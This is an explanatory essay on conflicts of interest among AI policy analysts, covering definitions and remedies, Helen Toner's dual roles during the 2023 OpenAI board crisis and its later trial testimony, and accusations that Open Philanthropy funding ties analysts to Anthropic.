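# Conflicts of interest among AI policy analysts: company jobs, shares and board seats

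## What counts as a conflict of interest for a policy analyst

AI policy analysts at think tanks, universities and nonprofits study and advise on how governments should treat artificial intelligence. They publish papers, testify before legislatures, brief officials and suggest wording for laws and standards. Many have a personal tie to an AI company, meaning a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general AI models. Some used to work at one. Others hold its shares, help to govern it, or are married to someone who does. Some critics suspect that these ties lead analysts to want too much regulation, and others suspect that they lead analysts to go easy on the companies. Defenders reply that people who know the companies from the inside give better advice.

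*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024) is an example of what policy analysts produce. Holden Karnofsky wrote it while he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He proposed that once a model reaches a named dangerous capability, its developer needs matching safeguards and has to hold the model back until they are ready. His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He argued that companies could adopt such rules voluntarily and that regulators might later enforce them.

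Few legislators could check whether the tests in that paper would catch a dangerous model, or what they would cost a developer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the industry facing regulation also generates and controls the data that regulators need. So readers take much of the research on trust, and research institutes know this. RAND's *Research Integrity* page, for example, opens with the belief that policy research should serve the public good, "not political or financial interests", and then lists reasons to trust RAND's work.

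### The definition and its parts

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described it as conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). A committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, revised this definition in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions about a primary one. This wording requires only that the circumstances create a risk, whereas Thompson's "tends to" could suggest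 that the influence is already at work.

The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare, and for a medical researcher, it is the validity of the research. For a policy analyst, it is presumably getting the answer right and reporting it candidly to readers.

Secondary interests are the other things a person might want. The committee lists money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Conflict policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly. The committee does not think money corrupts more than the other interests do. In a field as small as AI policy, the wish to keep old friends may influence an analyst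 as much as shares do, and it is much harder to disclose on a form.

The third part is the risk, so a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. People told they have a conflict often answer that they would never let money influence them, or ask critics to judge the work itself. The committee replies that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, that any inquiry thorough enough to try would be intrusive, and that most readers cannot judge the work, or cannot do so until the damage has happened. People can also be influenced without noticing. Saying that an analyst has a conflict therefore describes her situation and implies nothing about her honesty.

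Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others. The committee judges how likely undue influence is by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It judges the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences, and how accountable the person is to others. Analysts have a lot of discretion, which makes undue influence more likely. A clinical trial follows standard methods, often under a monitoring board, whereas a policy paper consists largely of judgement calls about which risks to weigh and which options to leave out. However, analysts don't make the policy decisions themselves, since an official or legislator still has to agree.

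Bias is a leaning in someone's judgement, and a conflict of interest is only one possible source of it. An analyst with no ties to any company may still be biased because she made up her mind about AI years ago. US ethics rules treat the two differently, leaving officials free to work on matters about which they hold political, religious or moral views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* (2014). Misconduct is also distinct from a conflict of interest. Once a gift or a shareholding has actually distorted someone's judgement, the National Academies committee treats the case as mainly another kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, which calls for other procedures.

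Many institutions also separate actual conflicts from apparent ones. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) of Brookings, a Washington think tank, covers actual conflicts, potential conflicts and the appearance of a conflict. The committee dislikes this distinction because it implies that no real conflict exists until somebody gives in to temptation, and because it lets the suspicions of badly informed people count as charges. In the committee's view, every conflict is partly a matter of appearance, because the people relying on a professional cannot see her motives. The committee would settle a charge by checking whether the circumstances match ones that a policy has specified, based on past experience. This seems right, but think tanks still have a practical reason to worry about suspicion, because a paper that readers distrust is much less useful even if all of it is sound.

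### How each tie could affect judgement

A past job can create a conflict of interest. Former employees may be lenient because they still like and trust the people they would have to criticise, while those who left on bad terms could be harsher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generally bind their scientists with extensive non-disclosure agreements. Some contracts also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company. An analyst under such terms can leave the most important fact out of a paper even if every sentence in it is honest.

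A **hoped-for job** can influence an analyst through money and ambition, nearly always in the company's favor, because she has reason not to annoy people who may hire her. It is also the hardest tie for a reader to see, because hoping for a job leaves no record. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, four months after Carnegie published his paper. The dates do not show that he had the job in mind when he wrote, and a reader in September 2024 could not have known either way.

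**Equity.** Shares, options and similar rights rise and fall in value with the company, so an analyst who holds them can gain or lose money from a rule that affects it. Which she can expect depends on the rule. If a testing requirement only costs the company money, she has a reason to oppose it. If the same requirement hurts smaller rivals more, or reassures customers, she has a reason to support it. Readers who know only that an analyst owns shares therefore can't tell which way to correct for them.

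Some conclusions would lose a shareholder money under almost any assumptions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a recruit to Anthropic acknowledged that holding its equity carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter argued that someone whose job includes assessing Anthropic's model should not stand to lose huge sums if the assessment finds further training unsafe.

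An analyst who sits on an AI company's board has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve the body or purpose in her charge, and also owes her readers candour. She learns things in confidence that she may not publish. The conflict usually favours the company, but a duty to a nonprofit mission can go against the company's commercial interest. The roles of analyst and director can also conflict in public, as they did for Helen Toner at OpenAI in 2023. The National Academies committee uses a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two duties when neither is clearly superior. An analyst on a board may see her position that way, but her think tank will say that her duty to readers comes first in her research.

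Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that can elect a majority of the company's board. A trustee who owns no shares gains nothing from a higher share price, but she still has a legal duty, inside information, some status and a share of the responsibility. Because she helps choose the company's directors, she will find it awkward to write that its governance has failed. Any bias would therefore be towards leniency about the company, and perhaps towards faith in this kind of oversight generally. If she is paid, she also has a financial reason to stay on.

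Think tanks differ on whether unpaid roles count. Brookings requires its staff to get approval before joining any board or advisory board, paid or unpaid. The *Conflicts of Interest Policy* of RUSI, a British defence think tank, gives paid board service, but not unpaid, as an example of an interest to declare. Brookings has the better rule, since a director's legal duty does not depend on whether she is paid.

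A spouse's or partner's stake in a company gives an analyst much the same financial interest as their own stake would. It also adds loyalty, because criticizing the company means criticizing someone at home. For example, a sentence just before the acknowledgements in Holden Karnofsky's paper says that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* page carries the same statement. His paper names three industry leaders with relatively detailed frameworks of the kind he recommends, and his household had a stake in two of those companies. One can argue either that wider adoption of such frameworks would have cost the two companies money or that it would have put their slower rivals at a disadvantage. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast page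 from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says his wife's role made it impossible for others to see him as independent "no matter where he worked".

**An employer's or funder's stake.** An analyst with no personal tie to a company may still depend on an institution that has one. The obvious influence is fear of losing funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a subtler one called industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and then leaves them alone. The favoured views gain prestige and the field shifts, even though nobody changes their mind or breaks a rule. Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* give scholars the final word on their own work. This protects against donors who meddle but doesn't prevent selection, which happens before anyone starts writing.

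Access to a company's models can create a conflict of interest, just as money can. In a footnote, Karnofsky warns that researchers are coming to rely on AI companies for the use of their models, which could make those companies harder to criticise. Funding or access from a company would tend to make an analyst more lenient, while funding from a philanthropist worried about AI catastrophe could make an analyst stricter. One person can also have several ties. When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was keeping, for the time being, his seat on the board of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

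### Four remedies

Suppose Dana, who studies AI at a think tank, owns shares in an AI company called Larch and sits on its advisory board. Her director asks her to write a paper on a bill that would make Larch test its models before release.

- Disclosure means telling readers or an employer about a tie. Dana tells her director about the shares and the board seat, and states both on the first page of the paper.
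- Recusal means staying out of particular work or decisions that a tie touches. Dana keeps her shares and her seat, and a colleague writes the paper.
- Divestment means selling or giving away a financial stake. Dana sells her Larch shares before she starts, so the fate of the bill no longer changes her wealth, although she still sits on the advisory board.
- Resignation means giving up one of the roles that conflict. Dana leaves Larch's advisory board or, if she would rather keep that seat, leaves the think tank.

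The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* adds two more options for US officials: a blind trust, and a waiver that lets them carry on despite the tie. Not every remedy suits every tie. Selling shares does not remove the tie created by a past job, and an analyst cannot decide alone to give up a spouse's shares.

### Why officials face a criminal law and think-tank staff do not

If Dana worked for the federal government, neither she nor her director could settle the matter informally. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. These interests include those of a spouse or minor child, any organisation they serve as director, trustee or employee, and any employer with whom they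 are negotiating for a job. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) gives the penalties as fines of up to $50,000 per violation or up to five years in prison. The President and Vice President are exempt.

The federal conflict-of-interest law carries a possible prison sentence, and a prosecutor does not have to prove corruption. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on an earlier version of the law, which Congress first passed in 1863 after a scandal over Civil War supplies. Wenzell, a banker, had advised the Budget Bureau on a power-plant contract while remaining a vice-president and director of First Boston, a firm that had a good chance of arranging the finance. He drew no salary from the government beyond $10 a day for subsistence. The Court held that he had broken the law even though he took no oath and nobody had shown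 that the government lost money. It said Congress had aimed at "conduct that tempts dishonor" as well as at dishonour itself, which is the same reasoning as in the medical definition.

The argument for treating analysts differently from officials is that analysts have less power. An official's advice feeds directly into a contract, ruling or regulation that binds other people, while a think-tank paper is an opinion that the government can ignore. Making it a crime to publish policy advice while owning shares would also raise free-speech problems. The Congressional Research Service observes that, even for officials, limiting the rules to financial interests may ease First Amendment difficulties.

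The statute covers rule-making for a single industry but not broad policy options directed at a large and diverse group, and a fair amount of AI policy writing is that broad. It does not cover past jobs, though a separate impartiality rule partly does. Under that rule, the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, treats officials as having a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year. Section 208 can apply to analysts who join a federal advisory committee as special government employees, meaning temporary or occasional staff. The appointing official may then waive the conflict by certifying that the need for their services outweighs it. Analysts who testify to Congress have a lighter duty. An undated House Science Committee witness form includes questions about federal grants, foreign payments and certain roles in organisations with an interest in the hearing.

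Otherwise analysts answer mostly to their employers, whose rules vary. Brookings requires scholars to list relevant outside activities on their public expert pages within 30 days if the activities needed approval, and to mention them in any publication to which they directly relate. It can impose recusal or resignation, and its heaviest sanction for a breach of the policy alone is dismissal. The policy fits AI company shares poorly because ownership counts as a "Material Interest" only above 5%. Mathews and Goldman put Anthropic's valuation at $60 billion in February 2025, so a scholar could have held 0.1% of the company, worth $60 million, and stayed far below that threshold. The policy's general ban on conflicts would still have applied, but somebody would have had to invoke it. Section 208 itself sets no minimum, although regulations exempt some holdings as too remote or too small to matter.

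RUSI asks staff to declare any equity that they, their relatives or members of their household hold in enterprises whose activities are close to its research. It prefers to resolve a conflict by keeping the person off the project entirely. It keeps the declarations in a confidential record, so readers of an analyst's paper may not know about her shares in an AI company even if RUSI's HR director does.

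## Helen Toner's two roles and the OpenAI board crisis

Helen Toner worked at a think tank that advises governments on AI, and for two years she also sat on the board of OpenAI. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. Before the end of November, the board had fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he had returned, and Toner had lost her seat. This clash between an analyst's two roles is unusually well documented because several of the people involved later testified under oath.

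### A board that answered to a mission

Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, when she joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) cited that job and her expertise in AI policy when it announced the appointment, so it knew that she wrote about AI policy for a living. According to her entry in the online encyclopedia doc.surf, Holden Karnofsky had invited her to take over his seat.

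OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When its founders realized that donors would not cover the cost of computing, they created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft and others invested billions of dollars in it. The nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023, the New York Times reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* that, according to the company's website, each director's fiduciary duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

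OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, commits it to more than most companies would accept. Under the charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. The mission also counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve this. OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building such a system first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it instead.

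The directors of an ordinary company serve the company and, through it, the shareholders. The directors of an American charity have to serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, which can't vote or sue as shareholders can, so its directors had a great deal of room to decide what their duty required.

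Toner had what the National Academies committee calls a conflict of obligation, rather than a financial one. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so a higher valuation would not have made her richer. But she owed loyalty to the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit and discretion about what she learned in the boardroom, and she also owed CSET's readers a candid account of the AI industry.

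### The argument of *Decoding Intentions*

The paper was Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It deals with a problem from the study of international relations. Governments and companies make promises about how they will use AI, and outsiders need a way to tell which ones to believe. *Decoding Intentions* recommends looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender can't go back on without losing money, reputation or political standing.

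They describe four ways in which a signal can be costly. A government or company can tie its own hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish it for backing out. In one of their examples, a board may discipline a chief executive who breaks a public pledge about data privacy. A government or company can also sink costs at the start, for example by building facilities to test AI systems. It can take on instalment costs, which recur in the future, as with long-term verification. Or it can pay reducible costs, which it may partly earn back, such as the cost of research into more interpretable models.

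Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments. One covers military AI, and the other covers the American promotion of "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and civil liberties. The third, which caused the trouble, is about companies releasing large language models.

That case study takes two examples of companies doing more than making statements. The first is the "system card" that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, a long document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. "Decoding Intentions" says that researchers received the card well but that it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, mainly because of the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used. Its success alarmed other technology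 companies, which looked for ways to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a fast-track "green lane" for new products. According to the paper, this looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. The paper also lists other people's complaints about OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of data annotators, and how easily users could get past the models' safeguards.

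The other example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. *Decoding Intentions* says this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. The delay was a credible signal because it cost Anthropic possible revenue. The paper adds that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms and not to win a larger share of the market later. This claim is the weakest part of the comparison. A costly delay can still have several motives, and Toner and her co-authors gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt about motives that outsiders can rarely check.

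OpenAI had publicly announced Toner's seat on its board, and a biography on the OECD's website listed it. However, neither CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* nor the executive summary on CSET's website mentions the seat. Authors usually disclose such ties elsewhere in a paper, so the omission is not evidence that anyone hid this one. But an official who read only the summaries would not have learned from them that one author helped govern one of the two companies compared.

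### From a reprimand to a firing

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board fired him. He then complained in an email to colleagues, seen by The New York Times, that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He said that he had reprimanded her and called the paper dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was then investigating over its use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work about how the public can make sense of the intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

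Senior people at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a director, then discussed whether Toner should be removed. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which summarises Charles Duhigg's reporting in The New Yorker, Altman spoke to directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Duhigg attributes this to a source familiar with the events. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and regarded the conversations as healthy boardroom debate.

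One seat mattered a lot because the board had only six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman needed two more votes for a majority. Without Toner, they would have needed only one more, and a majority could then have filled the vacant seats.

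Sutskever sided with the three outsiders instead. On Friday 17 November the four fired Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave almost no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them.

The dispute over whom the board served continued on a video call, where Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the remaining directors that they were endangering the company's future and so violating their responsibilities. Toner replied that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with the mission. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, relayed Toner's account of a company lawyer who told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once, which Toner called an intimidation tactic. Kwon and the lawyer were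 applying something like the ordinary corporate standard, under which a director who lets the company collapse has failed, while Toner was applying the standard on OpenAI's website.

Altman returned after four and a half days. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it, and Toner and McCauley left.

### What Toner, CSET and the outside review said

In a short interview with Axios, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described the centre's work as unbiased and nonpartisan and said that he knew nothing about OpenAI's governance. He pointed out that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to feel reassured, which made that power a costly signal of the kind the paper describes. He did not discuss whether a company's director should help to write a comparison between that company and a competitor, which was the question that bore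 on CSET's own conduct. CSET stood by the paper and in December 2023 still linked to it from *Costly signaling* (2023), a notice about an article by one of Toner's co-authors.

OpenAI's new board commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The reviewers found that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. In their view, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also criticised the board for moving fast without a full inquiry. The summary does not mention Toner's paper.

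Toner gave her own account at length that May on a podcast, The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said on the podcast that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She brought up the paper last. She thought the press had overplayed it, and that it mattered because Altman then started "lying to other board members" to get them to remove her. By then, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

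Much of this agrees with the outside review, even though the two sides cite the review against each other. Both accounts attribute the crisis to the board's loss of trust in Altman, not to a dispute over AI safety, but they disagree about whether he deserved to lose that trust.

### The evidence from *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's honesty, and jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley.

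Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. She blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single act, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying that she was used to the board not being informed about things. McCauley went further, testifying that people inside the company had copied Altman's lying until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

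The trial also produced more detail about the attempt to remove Toner. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director said she had never suggested it. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that when Altman testified, Musk's lawyer first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, then pressed him on the directors' accusations of dishonesty.

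Some of the evidence was awkward for Toner. Under questioning she confirmed that the board had not pulled Altman's or Brockman's personnel files, let either man give his side, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief in 2023, had no obvious reason to help either side. She testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, which supports the directors' complaint about him, but she also said that the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

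While Altman was out as chief executive, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever had said in an October 2025 deposition that other directors were a lot more supportive of the merger than he was, and that Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account. The talks ended quickly because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles.

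The trial lasted three weeks. The jury, which advised the judge, sided with OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The claims concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Toner should have co-written the paper or whether the board was right to fire Altman.

### Disloyalty, duty or pretext

Altman's complaint would be hard to answer at most companies. A director who thinks a competitor is more careful about safety normally says so in the boardroom, where she has a vote. If she publishes that opinion while a regulator is investigating the company, the regulator can quote her, and the other directors may well ask her to go. On this view, Toner hurt the company she was supposed to look after and helped its closest rival.

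The argument that Toner was disloyal depends on how much the paper harmed OpenAI. None of the reporting or testimony identifies a regulator, investor or customer who acted on it, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed it before Altman objected. The paper's passage on OpenAI relied on published documents and press reports, and it cited the GPT-4 system card as an example of a company doing more than talk.

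The merger talks look worse for Toner at first, because she had praised Anthropic in October and was ready in November to consider handing OpenAI to Anthropic's chief executive. But by then the board had fired Altman and OpenAI was at risk of falling apart, so the directors were considering whatever options they had left. OpenAI's charter also provides for helping a safer rival under some conditions, although those conditions were hardly met in 2023. Both the paper and the talks are what one would expect from someone who sincerely thought Anthropic was the more careful company. A fixed opinion of that kind may be a bias, but none of the accounts reports that she had a stake in Anthropic. She did have social ties to the company: she had worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky, whose board seat she had taken, is married to Anthropic's president. These ties might have influenced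 her judgement, though the evidence does not show that they did.

Toner's defenders cite OpenAI's charter. They argue that if a director's first duty is to humanity, and the public needs to know which AI companies keep their promises, then keeping quiet to protect OpenAI from a regulator would itself breach that duty. They also argue that readers have no reason to believe an analyst's praise for a company she can never criticise.

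This shows fairly convincingly that she was free to publish, but much less convincingly that she was obliged to. She had powers that no other think-tank researcher had, including a vote on who ran the company, and a few paragraphs in a paper about international signalling were a weak way to serve humanity by comparison. A director's duty to the mission also includes some duty to the organisation meant to carry it out, at least as long as the director thinks it can do so. Her co-authors, who had no such duty, could have made the same points.

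The charter doesn't release a director from confidentiality either, and the conflict may have kept relevant information from readers. The paper says that the earlier use of ChatGPT's underlying model was "presumably" why OpenAI had not felt the need for more detailed safety testing. This was a guess about the company's reasons, although Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was a director. By her later account, she also knew that the board had first heard of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. That was highly relevant to a paper about whether outsiders can trust AI companies' signals, since OpenAI was presenting its board as a safeguard. She did not disclose it publicly until May 2024, after she had left the board. She may have had good reasons to keep it to herself, and a serving director normally would. But the quarrel over the paper was almost entirely about whether it was too hard on OpenAI,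 and by her own account it left out something considerably worse than anything it said about the company.

Some observers at the time thought that the paper was a pretext and that Altman mainly wanted Toner off the board. He had a motive, because her removal would have changed the balance of votes. The best evidence that he campaigned against her is testimony that he attributed to a director a view which that director denied holding. Altman admitted that he handled the matter clumsily. But he could have been sincerely angry about the paper and also have seen an opportunity in it. He was facing a federal investigation, which would have given him a real reason to be annoyed. Most of the evidence against him also comes from people who voted to fire him and have that decision to justify.

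The sequence of events suggests that the paper was not the board's excuse to fire Altman. Toner says the directors were already discussing his removal. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and the complaints about the startup fund and ChatGPT's launch had nothing to do with CSET. The attempt to remove Toner seems to have been one more grievance among many, though quite possibly the one that made the directors hurry.

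Even if the pretext theory is right, it explains only why Altman made so much of the paper. Toner could still have had a real conflict of interest, and her position was awkward whatever his motives were.

### What disclosure, recusal or resignation would have changed

A prominent note about Toner's board seat would have helped readers, though not very much, and a rule like Brookings' would have required one in the paper itself. Readers who saw the note would probably have expected the paper to be favorable to OpenAI and been puzzled to find criticism. The note would not have satisfied Altman either, because he already knew about the seat. He objected that criticism from a director carries extra weight, and a note on the first page would have made it more obvious that the criticism came from a director.

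Recusal would have suited the problem better. Imbrie and Daniels could have written the case study on companies without Toner and stated that she had recused herself because of her role at OpenAI. The facts in it were public, so they would not have needed her. Altman could still have complained that her name was on the cover, so CSET might have done better to publish the case study as a separate paper without her. This would have taken some extra editing and removed most of the basis for the reprimand. Repeated recusal would have been harder, though, because OpenAI was so central to AI policy by 2023 that an analyst who avoided everything touching it would soon have had little left to write about.

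Neither step would likely have saved the board, though recusal could at most have prevented one dispute. The distrust of Altman predated the paper and had other sources, and the pressure over the vacant seats would have remained.

Giving up one of the roles would have ended the conflict, but with greater drawbacks. If Toner had left the board in October 2023, she would have given Altman the vacancy he was reportedly seeking, and OpenAI would have lost one of its few directors with no financial reason to please investors. If she had left CSET, she would have given up the work OpenAI had chosen her for. A better time to choose between the roles was probably 2021, when she joined the board, or early 2023, after ChatGPT had turned OpenAI from a research laboratory with an odd structure into a company that CSET could hardly avoid discussing.

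Toner lost her OpenAI board seat in the settlement of November 2023, so she no longer had to choose between the two roles. She stayed at CSET and by 2025 was its interim executive director. That year, an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked her about a data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI had promoted as a win for democracy. She replied, "It certainly looks cynical to me."

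## The view that company ties push analysts towards regulation

Opponents of AI regulation accuse analysts with ties to Anthropic of helping the company by asking for stricter laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Sacks also said that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

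Sacks was talking about a company, and everyone expects companies to lobby for themselves. The accusation against analysts needs a longer argument:

1. An investor in Anthropic pays for much of Washington's research on AI policy, and some of the researchers have links to the company themselves.
2. These ties give the researchers a reason to favour rules that suit Anthropic, whether or not they notice it.
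3. They recommend licences and compulsory testing for advanced AI, and some of them enter government and help to write the rules.
4. Anthropic can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't, so it ends up with fewer competitors.

The argument can hold even if analysts are honest. An analyst may believe everything in her paper on licensing, and the paper may still help Anthropic while readers take it for independent work. But the argument depends on all four steps, and the evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the last.

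### Where the money comes from

Most versions of the argument start with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They work through Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation they co-founded, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

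Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) traced Open Philanthropy's money to think tanks, congressional offices and federal agencies. The table lists some of the grants it reported and a later grant reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

| Recipient | What it does | Grants |
|---|---|---|
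| CSET | Think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | Think tank | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI | $5.2 million in 2022 |
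| Redwood Research | Researches AI safety | $36 million in November 2025 |

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and served as a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote. The size of his stake is less certain. It had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The New York Times wrote in November 2026 that it would be worth billions, in an article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's valuation grew 25-fold between February 2025 and November 2026, when it went public at $1.5 trillion. Even after some dilution, a $500 million stake could easily have become several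 billion.

The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times that they had moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling them. He declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether Good Ventures or another body holds the shares. The transfer largely removes the grounds for the charge that Moskovitz funds AI policy research to make himself richer, but does less to reduce the conflict of interest at the groups he funds. In 2023 he promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and if some of those returns reach policy groups, their budgets will depend partly on Anthropic's share price. This link to policy groups is an inference, since the nonprofit could spend the money on other causes, such as malaria nets.

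The older grants in the table came mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which Open Philanthropy was originally set up to give away. Critics are therefore wrong to say that Anthropic's money built CSET, though they are right that CSET's main donor became an investor in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and RAND also have personal links to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023, though Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, used to run Open Philanthropy and once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion, and he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September.

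Some critics inflate the sums. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, describes "captive think tanks" with Moskovitz at the centre. According to the New York Post, the total consists of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion in public pledges. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's coverage and calls it deceptive. The pledge figure is identical to an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what Anthropic's seven founders had promised to charity of every kind. If the pledge figure comes from that estimate, most of the $43 billion has not yet been given to anyone.

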